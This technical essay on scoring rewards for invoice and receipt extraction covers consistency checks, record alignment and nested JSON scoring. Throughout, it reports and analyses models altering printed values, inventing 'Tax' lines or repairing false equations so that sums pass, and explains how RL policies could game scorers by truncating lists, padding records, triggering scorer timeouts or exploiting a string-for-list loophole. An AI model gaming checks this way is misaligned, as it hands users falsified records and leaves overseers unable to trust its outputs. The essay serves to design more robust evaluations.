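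*EviBench* (2026), a test of product understanding in which evidence may be missing or contradictory, reports a separate hallucination rate, which is the share of valid outputs that answer where they should abstain, give a wrong value, or cite a source that wasn't in the input. This definition is broader than that of Ferguson and colleagues because it includes wrong values on filled fields. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero, so the paper advises reading the rate together with answering accuracy. Because the rate excludes invalid outputs, a model could also lower its rate by breaking the schema on difficult documents, so the paper reports the share of outputs that are valid as well.

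Averaging the two accuracies gives both extreme outputs a score of 50% on any form with filled and blank fields, however many are blank. But using the average as a reward encourages overfilling on the forms with the most blanks. With 12 filled fields and 28 blank ones, each blank counts for only 12/28 as much as a filled field, so c drops to 0.43. For s = 0.9, the policy should then answer whenever p exceeds 0.32.

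Subtracting the all-null baseline works well for reporting. If b is the score of an all-null output, the adjusted score is

(F1 − b) / (1 − b).

On the 40-field form, the output with 9 of the 12 values drops from 0.93 to 0.75, the share of the values it found. The all-null output gets 0, and the output with 28 invented values gets −1.33. On the Harbour invoice, where b is 0.17, an output that misreads only the total drops only from 0.94 to 0.92. The adjustment doesn't help with GRPO, because the baseline is the same for every attempt at a document and so doesn't change which attempts score above the group's average.

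A scorer can also give less credit for blanks that are easy to predict. Let f be the share of documents in which a field has a value. A correct blank could score f, and an invented value −(1 − f). If 90% of invoices show a VAT number, correctly leaving that field blank scores 0.9. If 2% show a customs number, a correct blank scores 0.02 and an invented number scores −0.98. The difference c between the two scores is always 1, so the incentive to invent doesn't grow, and always leaving a field blank scores at most 0.25 on average. Under GRPO this again trains the same policy as scoring 1 for a correct blank and 0 for an invention, so its advantage is in reporting and comparing models. It also requires a reasonable estimate of f, which won't be available for a new document type.

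None of these changes affects guessing on a filled field. To discourage that, the scorer has to subtract something for a wrong value. Suppose the policy knows that the value exists and has a probability q of getting it right. If the reward is 1 for a right value, −w for a wrong one and 0 for a blank, answering is better when q > w/(1 + w). A penalty of 1 therefore requires q to be above one half, and a penalty of 9 requires it to be above 90%. The smudged invoice number from the section on string similarity has three equally likely readings, so q is one third. The policy should guess if there is no penalty and leave the field blank if w = 1. At w = 0.5, both choices have the same expected reward.

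The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. A wrong bank account number may justify a large w, while a misspelled line description probably doesn't need one. A large penalty also increases the effect of the scorer's own mistakes. Suppose a policy gets the seller's name right 95% of the time, but the scorer rejects 30% of the right names because of variants such as "Limited" for "Ltd". Only 66.5% of its answers earn the reward. With w = 1, the expected reward for answering is still positive, but with w = 3 it is −0.34, and the policy would learn to leave out names it can usually read correctly.

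## Checks between fields and values invented to satisfy them

A wrong value often conflicts with another value in the same output. If a model reads the Harbour total as 87.00, the total no longer equals the subtotal plus VAT, and a program can detect this with a consistency check, which needs no answer key. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI in companies, lists the usual checks for invoices: the lines should sum to the subtotal within a tolerance, tax and total should reconcile, and the invoice date should come before the due date.

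Suppose the Harbour schema also has fields for the subtotal and the VAT amount, which brings the answer key to 18 cells. Every check in the table lets some wrong outputs through.

| Check | On the Harbour invoice | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines sum to the subtotal | 30.00 + 20.00 + 15.00 = 65.00 | Lines of 32.00, 18.00 and 15.00 |
| Subtotal plus VAT equals the total | 65.00 + 13.00 = 78.00 | Subtotal and VAT swapped |
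| Due date not before invoice date | No due date, so nothing to check | An invented due date of 3 May |
| VAT number fits its pattern and checksum | No VAT number, so nothing to check | GB123456782 |
| Currency fits the seller's country | Pounds and Bristol | Pounds and "London" |

A checksum is an arithmetic rule built into an identifier. The rule for a British VAT number multiplies the first seven digits by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, adds up the products, and then adds the number formed by the last two digits. In the older of the rule's two versions, the total must be divisible by 97. GB123456789, the invented number from the first section, gives 112 + 89 = 201 and fails both versions. GB123456782 is also invented, but it gives 194 and passes the older version. Checksums work very well against misreadings. The one in an IBAN catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two different neighbouring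 digits. Checksums offer less protection against a model that can work out the last two digits itself.

### Plausible, consistent and correct

A value is plausible if it could appear in its field on some invoice. An output is consistent if its values pass the checks between fields, and correct if those values match the source invoice.

| Output | Line amounts | Subtotal | VAT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
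| Plausible, not consistent | 30.00, 20.00, 15.00 | 65.00 | 13.00 | 87.00 |
| Consistent, not correct | 32.00, 18.00, 15.00 | 65.00 | 13.00 | 78.00 |
| Correct | 30.00, 20.00, 15.00 | 65.00 | 13.00 | 78.00 |

The middle output adds 2.00 to one line and subtracts it from another. There are about 21 million ways to split 65.00 into three positive amounts in whole pence, and all of them pass the sum check. An extra record can also hide a mistake. If a model drops the second purchase of rope, the lines sum to only 50.00, but an invented line "Tax, 15.00" brings the total back to 65.00. The two sum checks also don't cover 12 of the 18 cells, including the invoice number and all the quantities.

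### Documents whose own sums are wrong

If Harbour had added up its lines wrongly and printed a subtotal of 66.00 and a total of 79.00, a faithful output would fail the check, while an output that changed the last line from 15.00 to 16.00 would pass.

Some documents contain totals that don't match their own figures. *TableVision* (2026) describes how old printed tables of votes were recovered, using the printed totals to check the readings. In two columns for one county, the cells sum to 2,296 and 1,804, but the printed totals are 2,298 and 1,803. Rereading every cell at pixel level changed nothing, so the reference data keeps the printed totals. The same check did expose a misreading elsewhere, of a digit that could be a 1 or a 4, but it would have missed a misreading that left the column sum unchanged.

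*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of such checks. They relabelled two sets of receipts, CORD and SROIE, to fit a 53-field schema with arithmetic rules. After an annotator had corrected the labels, 3.5% of the CORD receipts and 4.5% of the SROIE receipts still failed a rule. Most often, this was because the program confused commas with decimal points. The next most common causes were discounts that the schema couldn't represent and amounts that nobody could read. Wrong arithmetic on the receipt itself was the least common cause. A check may therefore reject a faithful output more often because of faults in the check than because of the shop's errors.

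### Values that models change or make up

In ReceiptBench's error analysis, Gemini-3-Pro produced about twice as many hallucinations as the small tuned model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Gemini invented invoice numbers and also inferred cities from currency signs, such as "London" from "£". A check that the city matches the currency can't catch the second error, because the city was guessed from the currency.

Wang and colleagues also found models, particularly Gemini, changing a line's price to make the lines add up to the total, or adding a "Tax" line that wasn't on the receipt. When the total was missing, models sometimes returned the sum of the lines. *LAVA* (2026), a paper on auditing financial documents, gives similar examples. In one, a pipeline invented a number to make the arithmetic reach the stated total. In another, to pass a date-order check, it filled in a missing start date with the payment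 date, which was one day before the end date.

These errors, observed in evaluations, don't prove that any model learned to game a check. Wang and colleagues don't say how often models altered a price, or how often an ordinary misreading would have produced a matching sum by chance.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) make that comparison for handwritten arithmetic in *DiploMat*. They assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded pen strokes and asked models to transcribe them. A repair is a transcription that turns the false equation into the true one, such as 37 × 9 = 333. They used each model's usual digit confusions to calculate how many repairs misreading alone would produce. For ten open models, the calculation predicted about 42 repairs in total, but the models made 431. Nine of the ten met a criterion that required repairs to be at least twice as frequent as predicted. Claude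 Opus 5.5 made 11 repairs, compared with 1.6 predicted. GPT-6.1 Sol's 10 repairs, compared with 2.9 predicted, were too few for a firm conclusion.

When asked only about the digit, the models usually gave it as written, and they copied typed versions of the false equations almost perfectly. Repairs made up 0.9% to 8.0% of the open models' readings of false equations, depending on the model. No consistency check can find these repairs, because the repaired equation is true. The test used clean images of single equations, so the rates on invoices could be quite different.

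### How much a pass is worth

Hemmer and colleagues measured how well the checks pick out good extractions. They first discarded outputs with values that didn't appear word for word in the recognized text, then those that broke an arithmetic rule. With two models not trained on the task, the arithmetic step raised the F1 of the remaining outputs by 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points. But at most 4.5% of the outputs that passed every check were entirely correct, and in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, none were.

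This is partly because the program calculates missing values before it runs the checks. If a model extracts only the lines, the program calculates the totals from them, so the totals agree. If a value is missing and can't be calculated, the program skips the checks that need it. A model that tries to extract more fields therefore has more chances to fail.

The checks are more informative for a model that already extracts well. After training on the correct CORD labels, Ministral-8B got 74% of the receipts entirely right, and 85% of its outputs passed. The published percentages imply this breakdown per 100 receipts:

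| | Passes every check | Fails a check |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely right | 71 | 3 |
| At least one error | 14 | 12 |

Outputs that fail the checks are worth reviewing, since 12 of the 15 contain an error. But the checks miss 14 of the 26 outputs with errors, so passing them is weaker evidence that an output is correct.

Pass rates are also easy to raise without improving accuracy. When Hemmer and colleagues drew 16 outputs per CORD receipt and kept one that passed, the share of receipts with a passing output rose from 44% to 83%, while F1 among those outputs fell from 74.0 to 71.5. Some of the fall could come from harder receipts entering the group. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) shows the same problem in solar-cell data. A cell's efficiency should equal the product of its current, voltage and fill factor, divided by the incoming light power. The rule holds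 for 99.6% of the entries extracted by a language model and 82.2% of those entered by hand. But the database enforces the rule when it adds the model's entries, so the comparison doesn't show that the model extracts data more accurately than people do.

### The argument for rewarding consistency

The case for including such checks in a training reward has five steps:

1. A check costs almost nothing to run.
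2. It needs no answer key, so training can use any invoice.
3. Correct outputs nearly always pass.
4. Misread outputs often fail.
5. A policy will therefore raise its pass rate by reading better.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises hold, because a policy can also pass the checks by changing a line item or, if the scorer skips checks with missing values, by leaving fields blank. With no answer key, it could return the same invented invoice every time, with one line item of 1.00, no VAT and a total of 1.00. As for the premises, nobody disputes the cost of the checks or that they need no labels. Roughly 96% of correct outputs pass on the relabelled receipts, and the table above partly supports the claim that misread ones fail.

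An answer key reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reward is the share of correct cells plus a bonus if the sums work. In the version of the Harbour invoice with the misprinted subtotal of 66.00, changing the last line to 16.00 makes one of the 18 cells wrong, which lowers the reward by 0.056 but earns the bonus. Any bonus above 0.056 therefore gives the policy a higher reward for falsifying the line. A gate, meaning a condition that sets the whole reward to zero when it fails, is worse because the faithful output would get 0 and the falsified one 0.94.

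Repair is sometimes legitimate. If the amount for the shackles is smudged, the other figures show that it must be 20.00, which helps someone paying the invoice. For an auditor, though, a repaired figure hides the error the audit is meant to find. The arithmetic also can't show which figure is wrong when several are uncertain. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that cropping each symbol and reading it alone reduced repairs, but it also lowered the share of exact transcriptions among true equations by at least 24 percentage points.

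Training experiments give the argument some support. Hemmer and colleagues trained three models on outputs from Pixtral-12B, once with all the outputs and once with only those that passed every filter. Filtering raised F1 by 2.0 to 7.7 points on CORD and by 2.1 to 2.5 on SROIE. The pass rate on CORD rose much more, by 15 to 19 points. Pixtral was not trained on these checks, so it could not have learned to satisfy them. Reinforcement learning selects repeatedly from the policy's own outputs, so the policy has far more opportunity to find easy ways to pass. The filters also required each value to appear in the text, so the arithmetic checks may not account for all of the gains.

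Wang and colleagues go further and credit an "arithmetic reward" with making outputs consistent without harming their faithfulness to the page. But the only reward formula in their paper, the average of field scores described in the section on blank fields, has no term for sums, though they did use a sum check on the human annotations. The formula for an arithmetic reward might be in their code, but readers can't judge the claim without it. The paper also reports no pass rate for sums, and F1 on line items fell slightly after reinforcement learning, from 0.648 to 0.622 for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.646 to 0.637 for the larger.

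### Safer ways to use the checks

A failed check can trigger human review instead of lowering a reward. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) applies this to the budget of the Indian state of Karnataka, for which there was no answer key. It compares totals at several levels of the budget and traces each failure to particular pages and rows, which someone can review or extract again. Some of these totals come from different pages, and a model that extracts those pages separately can't adjust one figure to match the other.

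How much the flags help depends on the kind of error. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined rule checks with evidence about legibility, position on the page and agreement between two models to decide which fields a bank could accept without review. The rule checks added little because the wrong values were well-formed and the documents had no identifiers with checksums. In one case, a model returned the time of printing as the issue date, which was still a valid date. Jin and colleagues expect the rules to help more with trade orders, which contain identifiers with checksums.

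*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends reporting each check separately, so that a coincidental match can't hide an unsupported value. It also recommends storing the printed text apart from its interpretation. A reviewer could then see that the smudged 20.00 came from subtraction.

If a developer still wants to reward consistency, the bonus should require every number in the sum to be correct. When the answer key covers all of them, the consistency check adds no information, because correct amounts have the same sum as those in the document. The check is more useful without a key, when the scorer can require each number to appear on the page. The altered amounts 32.00 and 18.00 would then get no bonus. The scorer must also check each number's position, because swapping the amounts of the two rope lines uses only printed numbers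 and leaves the sum unchanged.

Training and test sets should also include documents with wrong sums. *Skill2Env* (2026), which generates practice tasks for AI agents, includes an invoice that charges €1,435 for five units at €285, although the product is €1,425. The task is to keep the billed amount and record the €10 correction separately. *FinBalance* (2026), an accounting benchmark, includes 23 records with deliberate inconsistencies, and a reviewer confirmed that each contains a real contradiction. An invoice benchmark can add similar errors by changing a printed subtotal and the matching value in the answer key. If accuracy during training rises on ordinary invoices but falls on the altered ones, the policy is probably learning to repair sums instead of extracting the printed values.

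Telling the model to copy errors exactly helps, but not enough to replace such tests. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), telling models not to correct anything eliminated roughly 30% to 50% of the extra errors they made on deliberately garbled text, but slightly increased errors on normal text. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that a similar instruction reduced repairs in all ten open models, but six still made them far more often than their misreadings would explain.

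## Matching lists of records

The scoring rules described so far compare one output value with one value in the answer key. For a list, the scorer must first pair predicted records with records in the key. This step is called alignment, and a bad alignment causes correct values to be scored as errors.

Suppose a model returns two lines for the Harbour invoice, first the single rope and then the pair of ropes, and leaves out the shackles.

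```json
"lines": [
  {"description": "Rope 20 m", "quantity": 1, "amount": 15.00},
  {"description": "Rope 20 m", "quantity": 2, "amount": 30.00}
]
```

Anyone comparing this output with the invoice would say that two records are right and one is missing. The answer key's list has 9 cells and the output's has 6, so F1 for the list is 2C / (6 + 9), where C is the number of correct cells. C depends entirely on how the output's records are matched to the key's.

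### Four methods of alignment

The simplest method compares records by position, starting with the first output record and the first key record. Here it compares the single rope with the pair of ropes, where only the description matches, and then the pair of ropes with the shackles, where nothing matches. C is therefore 1, and F1 is 2/15, or 0.13.

A scorer can also align records by an identity key, a field whose value should be unique to each record, such as a cheque number. The Harbour lines have no such field, and the description can't serve as one because "Rope 20 m" occurs twice. A program that indexes records by description would typically overwrite the first rope line with the second in both lists. It would then compare the answer key's line for one rope with the output's line for two, and again only one cell would match.

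Matching records by a real identifier heavily penalizes a misread identifier. If a record has ten fields and the model gets only the claim number wrong, matching by claim number counts ten missing cells and ten extra ones instead of a single error. Zhang and colleagues used claim numbers, cheque numbers and similar identifiers to compare the outputs of different systems while building their answer keys, but did not use them in their scorer. Someone paying claims might still prefer the harsher count, since filing nine correct values under the wrong claim does real damage.

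Optimal assignment gives each output record at most one partner and chooses the pairs so that the total number of matching cells is as high as possible. For the Harbour output, the counts are:

| | Key: 2 ropes | Key: shackles | Key: 1 rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: 1 rope | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Output: 2 ropes | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The best matching uses the two pairs that score 3 each, so C is 6 and F1 is 12/15, or 0.80. Precision is 100% and recall is 67%, which is an accurate summary of the output.

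Trying every pairing isn't feasible for long lists, since 20 records can be paired with 20 others in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time that grows roughly with the cube of the list's length. That is still slow for the longest list in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, which has 26,725 rows and would need a table of over 700 million counts. The scorer therefore pairs identical records first and runs the algorithm on the rest.

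Pairing identical records with each other can't lower the score. Suppose output record p is identical to key record g, but an assignment pairs p with g′ and p′ with g. Pairing p with g and p′ with g′ instead produces no more mismatches. Because p and g are identical, wherever p′ differs from g′, either p′ differs from g or p differs from g′. The old pairs therefore already had at least one mismatch there.

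Ferguson and colleagues use a language model to align the lists. The model receives the schema for one record, both lists and the scoring criteria for each field. It returns the matched pairs, the records in the key that the output missed and the output records that have no counterpart. The scorer then compares the values inside each matched pair. A language model can pair "D-shackle, galv." with "Galvanised shackle" even if the quantity and amount are both wrong, a match that counting identical cells would miss.

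A language model may align the same lists differently on two runs. It also has to process long lists in batches, which could separate records that belong together. A program should at least check that the model used each record only once. It may be safer for the program to choose the pairs and for the language model to judge only whether the paired records agree, as Liu and colleagues do in their evaluation.

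### The greedy shortcut

In training, a scorer may run many thousands of times, so speed matters. A greedy scorer takes the most similar pair first, then the most similar pair among the records still free, and so on. Here are the similarities for two output records and two key records:

| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Output 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The greedy method pairs 1 with A for 0.9, which leaves only 2 and B with 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The optimal assignment pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, for a total of 1.6. This happens when records resemble each other, as the two rope lines do. The greedy total is still always at least half the optimal total, because each greedy pair blocks at most two optimal pairs, and neither can have a higher similarity than the greedy pair.

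Liu and colleagues train a policy to write scripts that extract facts from web pages. They use greedy pairing for the training reward and optimal assignment for the final evaluation. If the reward calculation hasn't finished after 60 seconds, the scorer stops it and uses the average similarity of the pairs already found as an estimate for the remaining pairs.

If time runs out during the pairing, this estimate is probably too high, because the greedy method finds the best pairs first. For example, if a page has 1,000 facts in the key and 1,000 in the output, and the scorer stops after making 100 pairs with an average similarity of 0.95, it credits the output with a total of 950. If the other 900 pairs would have averaged 0.2, the true total is 275. A script can easily print any number of facts, so a policy could in principle learn to trigger the cutoff. That would raise the reward without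 an equal gain in the final evaluation.

### When order is part of the answer

Singh and colleagues deliberately match records by position because they consider record order part of the task for receipt lines, speaker turns and timeline events. Their scorer gives each value an address that includes its record's position in the list, so a correct value in the wrong position scores zero.

This is convincing for speaker turns. If an answer comes before its question, the transcript is wrong, even if every word is right. It's less convincing for receipts, since the customer owes Harbour £78.00 whichever line comes first. Order does matter for some receipt lines, such as "10% off the item above".

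Even where order matters, matching records by position is a crude check, because one omission shifts every record after it. A model that drops the first of 100 speaker turns and gets the other 99 right could score close to zero. A better method can skip records in either list but requires the matched records to appear in the same order in both. The Harbour output reverses the two rope lines, so this method can match only one of them correctly. C is 3 and F1 is 0.40, compared with 0.13 by position and 0.80 when order is ignored.

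*Document Intelligence Metrics* (DeGange, Gupta and colleagues) presents two versions of an edit distance for nested documents. One requires the lines to be in order, and the other matches them by optimal assignment. They applied both to four extraction systems on the CORD receipts. F1 was 1 to 6 percentage points higher when order didn't count. For Microsoft's commercial receipt model, it rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

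A scorer that ignores the order of records need not ignore the order of plain values in a list. Zhang and colleagues ignore the order of records but compare a list of strings or numbers inside a record as a single value, order included. A model that returns a product's colours as blue and red instead of red and blue therefore gets the whole field wrong. If order matters, the schema can include a separate field for it, such as a turn number, which the scorer can check like any other value.

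### Missing, extra and duplicate records

Some records may have no partner after alignment. Zhang and colleagues count the cells of a missing record against recall only and those of an extra record against precision only. Duplicates need no special rule, because each key record can have only one partner. If a model gets all three Harbour lines right but returns the shackles twice, the second copy counts as extra. Precision falls to 9/12, recall stays at 100%, and F1 is 0.86.

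This rule penalizes a missing record less than a wrong one. An output that omits the shackles scores 0.80, while one that includes a shackle line with all three values wrong scores 12/18, or 0.67. For single-valued fields, however, the same scorer penalizes a wrong value and a blank equally.

An assignment algorithm pairs as many records as it can, however little they have in common. That does little harm if the scorer then counts only identical cells. With a graded similarity, though, an invented record would earn credit for vaguely resembling one that the model missed. Wang and colleagues prevent this in two ways:

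- Two lines whose amounts differ by more than 0.05 can never form a pair.
- A pair counts only if its similarity is at least 0.75 and both lines agree on whether the item is a tax.

The similarity combines three string measures with an embedding measure, and the exact weights make little difference. On 400 hand-labelled samples, equal weights agreed with the annotators only one percentage point less often than tuned weights did. Four settings ranked five models in the same order.

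With these rules, ReceiptBench's scorer accepts or rejects whole lines. If a model reads the last rope's amount as 16.00 and gets everything else right, two of three lines count and F1 is 0.67. LlamaIndex's scorer would count eight of nine cells, for 0.89. The stricter score is somewhat justified, because an accountant can't book a line with the wrong amount. But it is less useful for finding faults, because misreading one digit lowers the score as much as missing a line and inventing another.

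### Lists inside records

Some records contain lists of their own. A monthly statement from Harbour might list deliveries, each with a date and the goods delivered. The scorer has to align the deliveries first, then the goods within each matched pair of deliveries. Zhang et al. and Ferguson et al. both describe this recursion.

Whether a scorer considers the goods when it pairs deliveries can change the score. If Harbour made two deliveries on 3 April, one of rope and one of shackles, a scorer that compares only dates can't distinguish them. It may pair the rope delivery with the shackle delivery and then mark every item in both as wrong. ANLS*, Peer and colleagues' edit-similarity score for JSON objects, avoids this by calculating the full score of every possible pair of records, inner lists included, before choosing which records to pair. This takes more computation, since two lists of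 50 deliveries make 2,500 possible pairs, and the goods within each pair must be matched too.

### Right values in the wrong record

A scorer could avoid alignment altogether by pooling the values of each field and checking, for example, whether each amount in the key occurs somewhere in the output. Khang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *KIEval*, show what this misses. Their example is a restaurant receipt:

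| | Key: count, price | Output: count, price |
|---|---|---|
| Siao mai babi | 4, 80,000 | 2, 60,000 |
| Ceker ayam | 3, 60,000 | 4, 42,000 |
| Bakpao | 2, 42,000 | 3, 80,000 |

Every name, count and price in the output is on the receipt, so the pooled F1 is 1. But the output has the wrong count and price for every dish.

KIEval first aligns the records by optimal assignment, maximizing the number of identical values. It then calculates one F1 for the values within matched records and another for whole records, which count as correct only if every value is correct. In the example, each output record shares exactly one value with each key record. Every complete assignment therefore matches three of the nine values, so F1 is 1/3 for values and 0 for records.

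A tie like this also makes accuracy figures for individual fields unreliable. The algorithm may pair the records by name, which makes all the names right and all the prices wrong, or by price, which does the opposite, and the total is the same either way.

Khang and colleagues also propose a score based on how much correction an output needs. It divides the number of correct values by the sum of correct values and corrections, where each correction adds, deletes or replaces one value. A wrong value therefore lowers the score as much as a missing one. The two-line Harbour output has six correct values and lacks the three for the shackles, so it scores 6 / (6 + 3), or 0.67, compared with an F1 of 0.80.

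The table shows their results on CORD, in percent. The paper reports no whole-record scores for the two general-purpose models.

| Model | Values, pooled | Values in matched records | Whole records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutXLM | 95.4 | 92.9 | 82.7 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 82.1 |
| Donut | 84.9 | 84.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 72.9 | – |
| Qwen2-VL | 77.1 | 77.1 | – |

The two LayoutLM-type models only label words, and a simple program then groups the words into records, so their loss of about three points partly reflects that program. The other three models generate the records directly and lose less than one point. On these receipts, models that produce structured output rarely put a correct value in the wrong record. The whole-record scores are much lower mainly because a single wrong value makes the whole record count as wrong. All five models are old, and receipts are short,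 so the result may not hold for tables with hundreds of similar rows.

### Padding the list

If only recall counts, extra records don't lower the score. If the shackle quantity is smudged, a policy could return ten shackle lines with quantities from 1 to 10, and optimal assignment would match the right one, giving 100% recall. F1 penalizes this heavily. Only 9 of the output's 36 cells are correct, so F1 is 18/45, or 0.40, while a single shackle line with the wrong quantity would score 0.89.

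Singh and colleagues' main score also divides by the number of cells in the answer key and ignores extra cells in the output. Padding the output with guesses gains little, because a guess earns credit only in exactly the right position.

F1 still leaves some room for guessing. Suppose a policy is considering another record with k cells, and expects e of them to be correct. F1 would change from 2C / (M + G) to 2(C + e) / (M + k + G), where M and G are the cells in the output and the key. This is an increase if

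e / k > C / (M + G) = F1 / 2.

Adding a guessed record therefore raises expected F1 if the record's expected share of correct cells is more than half the current F1. This threshold is 45% at an F1 of 0.90 and 20% at 0.40, so the incentive to guess is strongest for the policies that extract worst. A record with one correct cell out of three raises F1 whenever the current F1 is below 0.67.

Values shared across records make such guesses easy. On a 100-line invoice with five fields per line, the currency, VAT rate and unit might be the same on every line. A policy that returns 100 identical records with only those three values filled in gets 300 of 500 cells right, for an F1 of 0.60, without reading any of the items. If it returns 150 records, it still scores 0.48. A whole-record score gives this output zero, and so does ReceiptBench's rule against pairing records with different amounts. The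 schema's author could also move constant values out of the list, so that each counts only once.

The inequality also implies that dropping a doubtful record can lower F1, which seems to have happened in ReceiptBench. During reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen model's wrong invoice lines fell from 2,079 to 1,664, which Wang and colleagues present as a reduction in hallucinations. Precision on lines rose from 0.735 to 0.766, but F1 fell slightly. These figures imply that the number of correct lines also fell by about 310, which is about 43% of the overall reduction of roughly 725 lines. With F1 at 0.65, a line is worth including if it has a better than 32% chance of being right, so the model had become too cautious to maximize F1.

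### Splitting and merging records

A policy that can't match prices to items could put every value in a separate record without lowering its pooled score. In a six-line receipt example from Khang and colleagues, the output puts the name and price of one drink in separate records and omits the price of another item. The pooled F1 is 95.7%, but their correction-based score is 76.9% for values and 57.1% for whole records. If a policy split all three Harbour lines into nine one-value records, each key record could match only one of them, and only three of the nine values would count.

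Merging joins two records into one. A model might combine the Harbour rope lines as three ropes for 45.00, which still passes the check that the lines sum to the subtotal. The table shows what happens if the shackle line is right but the policy can't get either rope line entirely right.

| Rope lines in the output | F1 for cells | F1 for whole records | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both returned, one wrong value in each | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
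| Merged into one | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Both left out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The whole-record score is highest for the output that leaves the ropes out and lowest for the output with the most correct information. The cell score ranks the three outputs sensibly, but it is also the one that a policy can raise with common values. In this example, the mean of the two scores still favours returning both lines, which suggests combining them in a reward instead of using whole records alone.

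### A string in place of a list

ANLS* normally penalizes a list that is too short. If the key is a list with "Hello" and "World", a list with only "Hello" scores 0.5. But Peer and colleagues document an exception in which the plain string "Hello", outside any list, scores 1.0. In many question-answering datasets, a list in the key is a set of acceptable answers, any one of which is enough. To keep results on those datasets comparable, ANLS* treats the key this way whenever the key is a list and the output is a string.

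For extraction, this is a loophole. If an invoice schema asks for a list of delivery addresses and the answer key lists five, a policy can return the easiest one as a string and get full credit for the field. The field also counts as one value instead of five when the scorer averages over the object. The schema forbids a string there, so validating the output before scoring closes the loophole, provided invalid outputs get no credit.

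The documentation for version 0.0.12 of Peer and colleagues' software package describes the penalty for missing list elements but doesn't mention the exception, so it's unclear whether the code still contains it. Anyone planning to use the package as a reward can check by scoring "Hello" against the two-item list. A score of 1.0 means the exception still applies. Without it, the formula would treat the string as the wrong type and return 0.

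### Lists that stop early

The most common list error is probably truncation, where a model extracts the first part of a long list correctly and then stops. Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing documents of up to 10 pages with documents of more than 50. The figures are percentages, averaged over documents.

| System | F1, short | F1, long | Precision, long | Recall, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
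| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 83.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 35.8 | 71.2 | 33.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

Gemini's F1 falls by 60 points, almost entirely because its recall drops. Most of what it returns for long documents is correct, but it returns only about a quarter of what the answer key contains. A document with no output scores zero for precision as well as recall, and average precision is still 83.7%, so outright failures can't explain the drop. The prompt had told the model to list every row. On the 12 documents with tables of more than a thousand rows, Gemini scores 1.5%, and no model that has to answer in a single call reaches 10%.

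Only 20 of the documents are long, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to limits on how much a model can process in one pass. Claude Code, which isn't limited to one pass, loses only two points.

These models had not trained on the score, so their truncation reflects a limitation. Training on the score could teach a model to truncate deliberately, because F1 penalizes short lists only lightly. If a policy returns the first fraction x of a list without errors, precision is 1 and recall is x, so F1 is 2x / (1 + x). Returning half the list scores 0.67, and omitting the last tenth lowers the score by only about 0.05.

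A limit on output length makes stopping early the better strategy when the complete list would exceed it. Singh and colleagues, for instance, allow 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per answer in their tests. If a complete list needs 3,000 tokens, an attempt to return all of it is cut off mid-JSON, fails to parse and scores zero. An answer that closes the list after 60% of the records fits and scores 0.75. GRPO would then reinforce the shorter answer, and the policy might keep shortening lists even after someone raised the limit.

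Trainers can avoid this by setting the limit above the length of the longest answer key, or by having the policy extract a few pages at a time. It also helps to log the ratio of returned records to records in the key, separately for short and long lists. If that ratio falls on long lists while F1 rises on short ones, the policy is probably learning to stop early. When there is no answer key, a sum check or a printed record count can reveal missing lines.

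## Nested structures and how field scores become one number

JSON objects can contain other objects as well as lists, so a model can copy a value correctly and still put it in the wrong branch. Suppose the Harbour invoice also names a buyer, Quay Boats Ltd, without giving its address. The answer key for the two companies is:

```json
{
  "seller": {"name": "Harbour Supplies Ltd", "address": "Bristol, UK"},
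  "buyer":  {"name": "Quay Boats Ltd"}
}
```

A model returns the right address but attaches it to the buyer:

```json
{
  "seller": {"name": "Harbour Supplies Ltd"},
  "buyer":  {"name": "Quay Boats Ltd", "address": "Bristol, UK"}
}
```

All three values are on the invoice, but a driver using this record would deliver the rope back to Harbour. Scorers compare such objects in three main ways.

### Paths, recursion and edits

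Flattening gives each value a path, such as `seller.address`, so that values at matching paths can be compared. The answer key and the output each have three path-value pairs, and two of them match, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared pairs by the number of distinct pairs across both objects. That gives 2/4, or 0.50, for the same error.

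A recursive scorer starts at the top of the schema, scores the fields inside each object and passes the result up. If it takes the mean at each level, the seller scores 0.5 because its address is missing, the buyer scores 0.5 because its address should be blank, and the whole object scores 0.5. Ferguson and colleagues work through the schema recursively, which lets each field have its own comparison rule. Drchal (2026) does the same in *Object Aligner*, a program for comparing JSON objects.

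Tree edit distance counts the edits that turn one object into the other. *JEDI* (Hütter, Augsten and colleagues, 2022) represents a JSON document as a tree with one node for each object, list, key and single value. Deleting a node, inserting one or changing a label counts as one edit. Moving the address takes four edits, two to delete its key and value under the seller and two to insert them under the buyer. Zhao and colleagues divide the distance by the size of the tree, though they use their own kind of tree. Each tree here has 11 nodes, so the same division gives a similarity of 1 − 4/11, or 0.64.

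The three methods differ more if the address is itself an object with a street, a city and a postcode.

| Method | Address as one string | Address as three fields |
|---|---|---|
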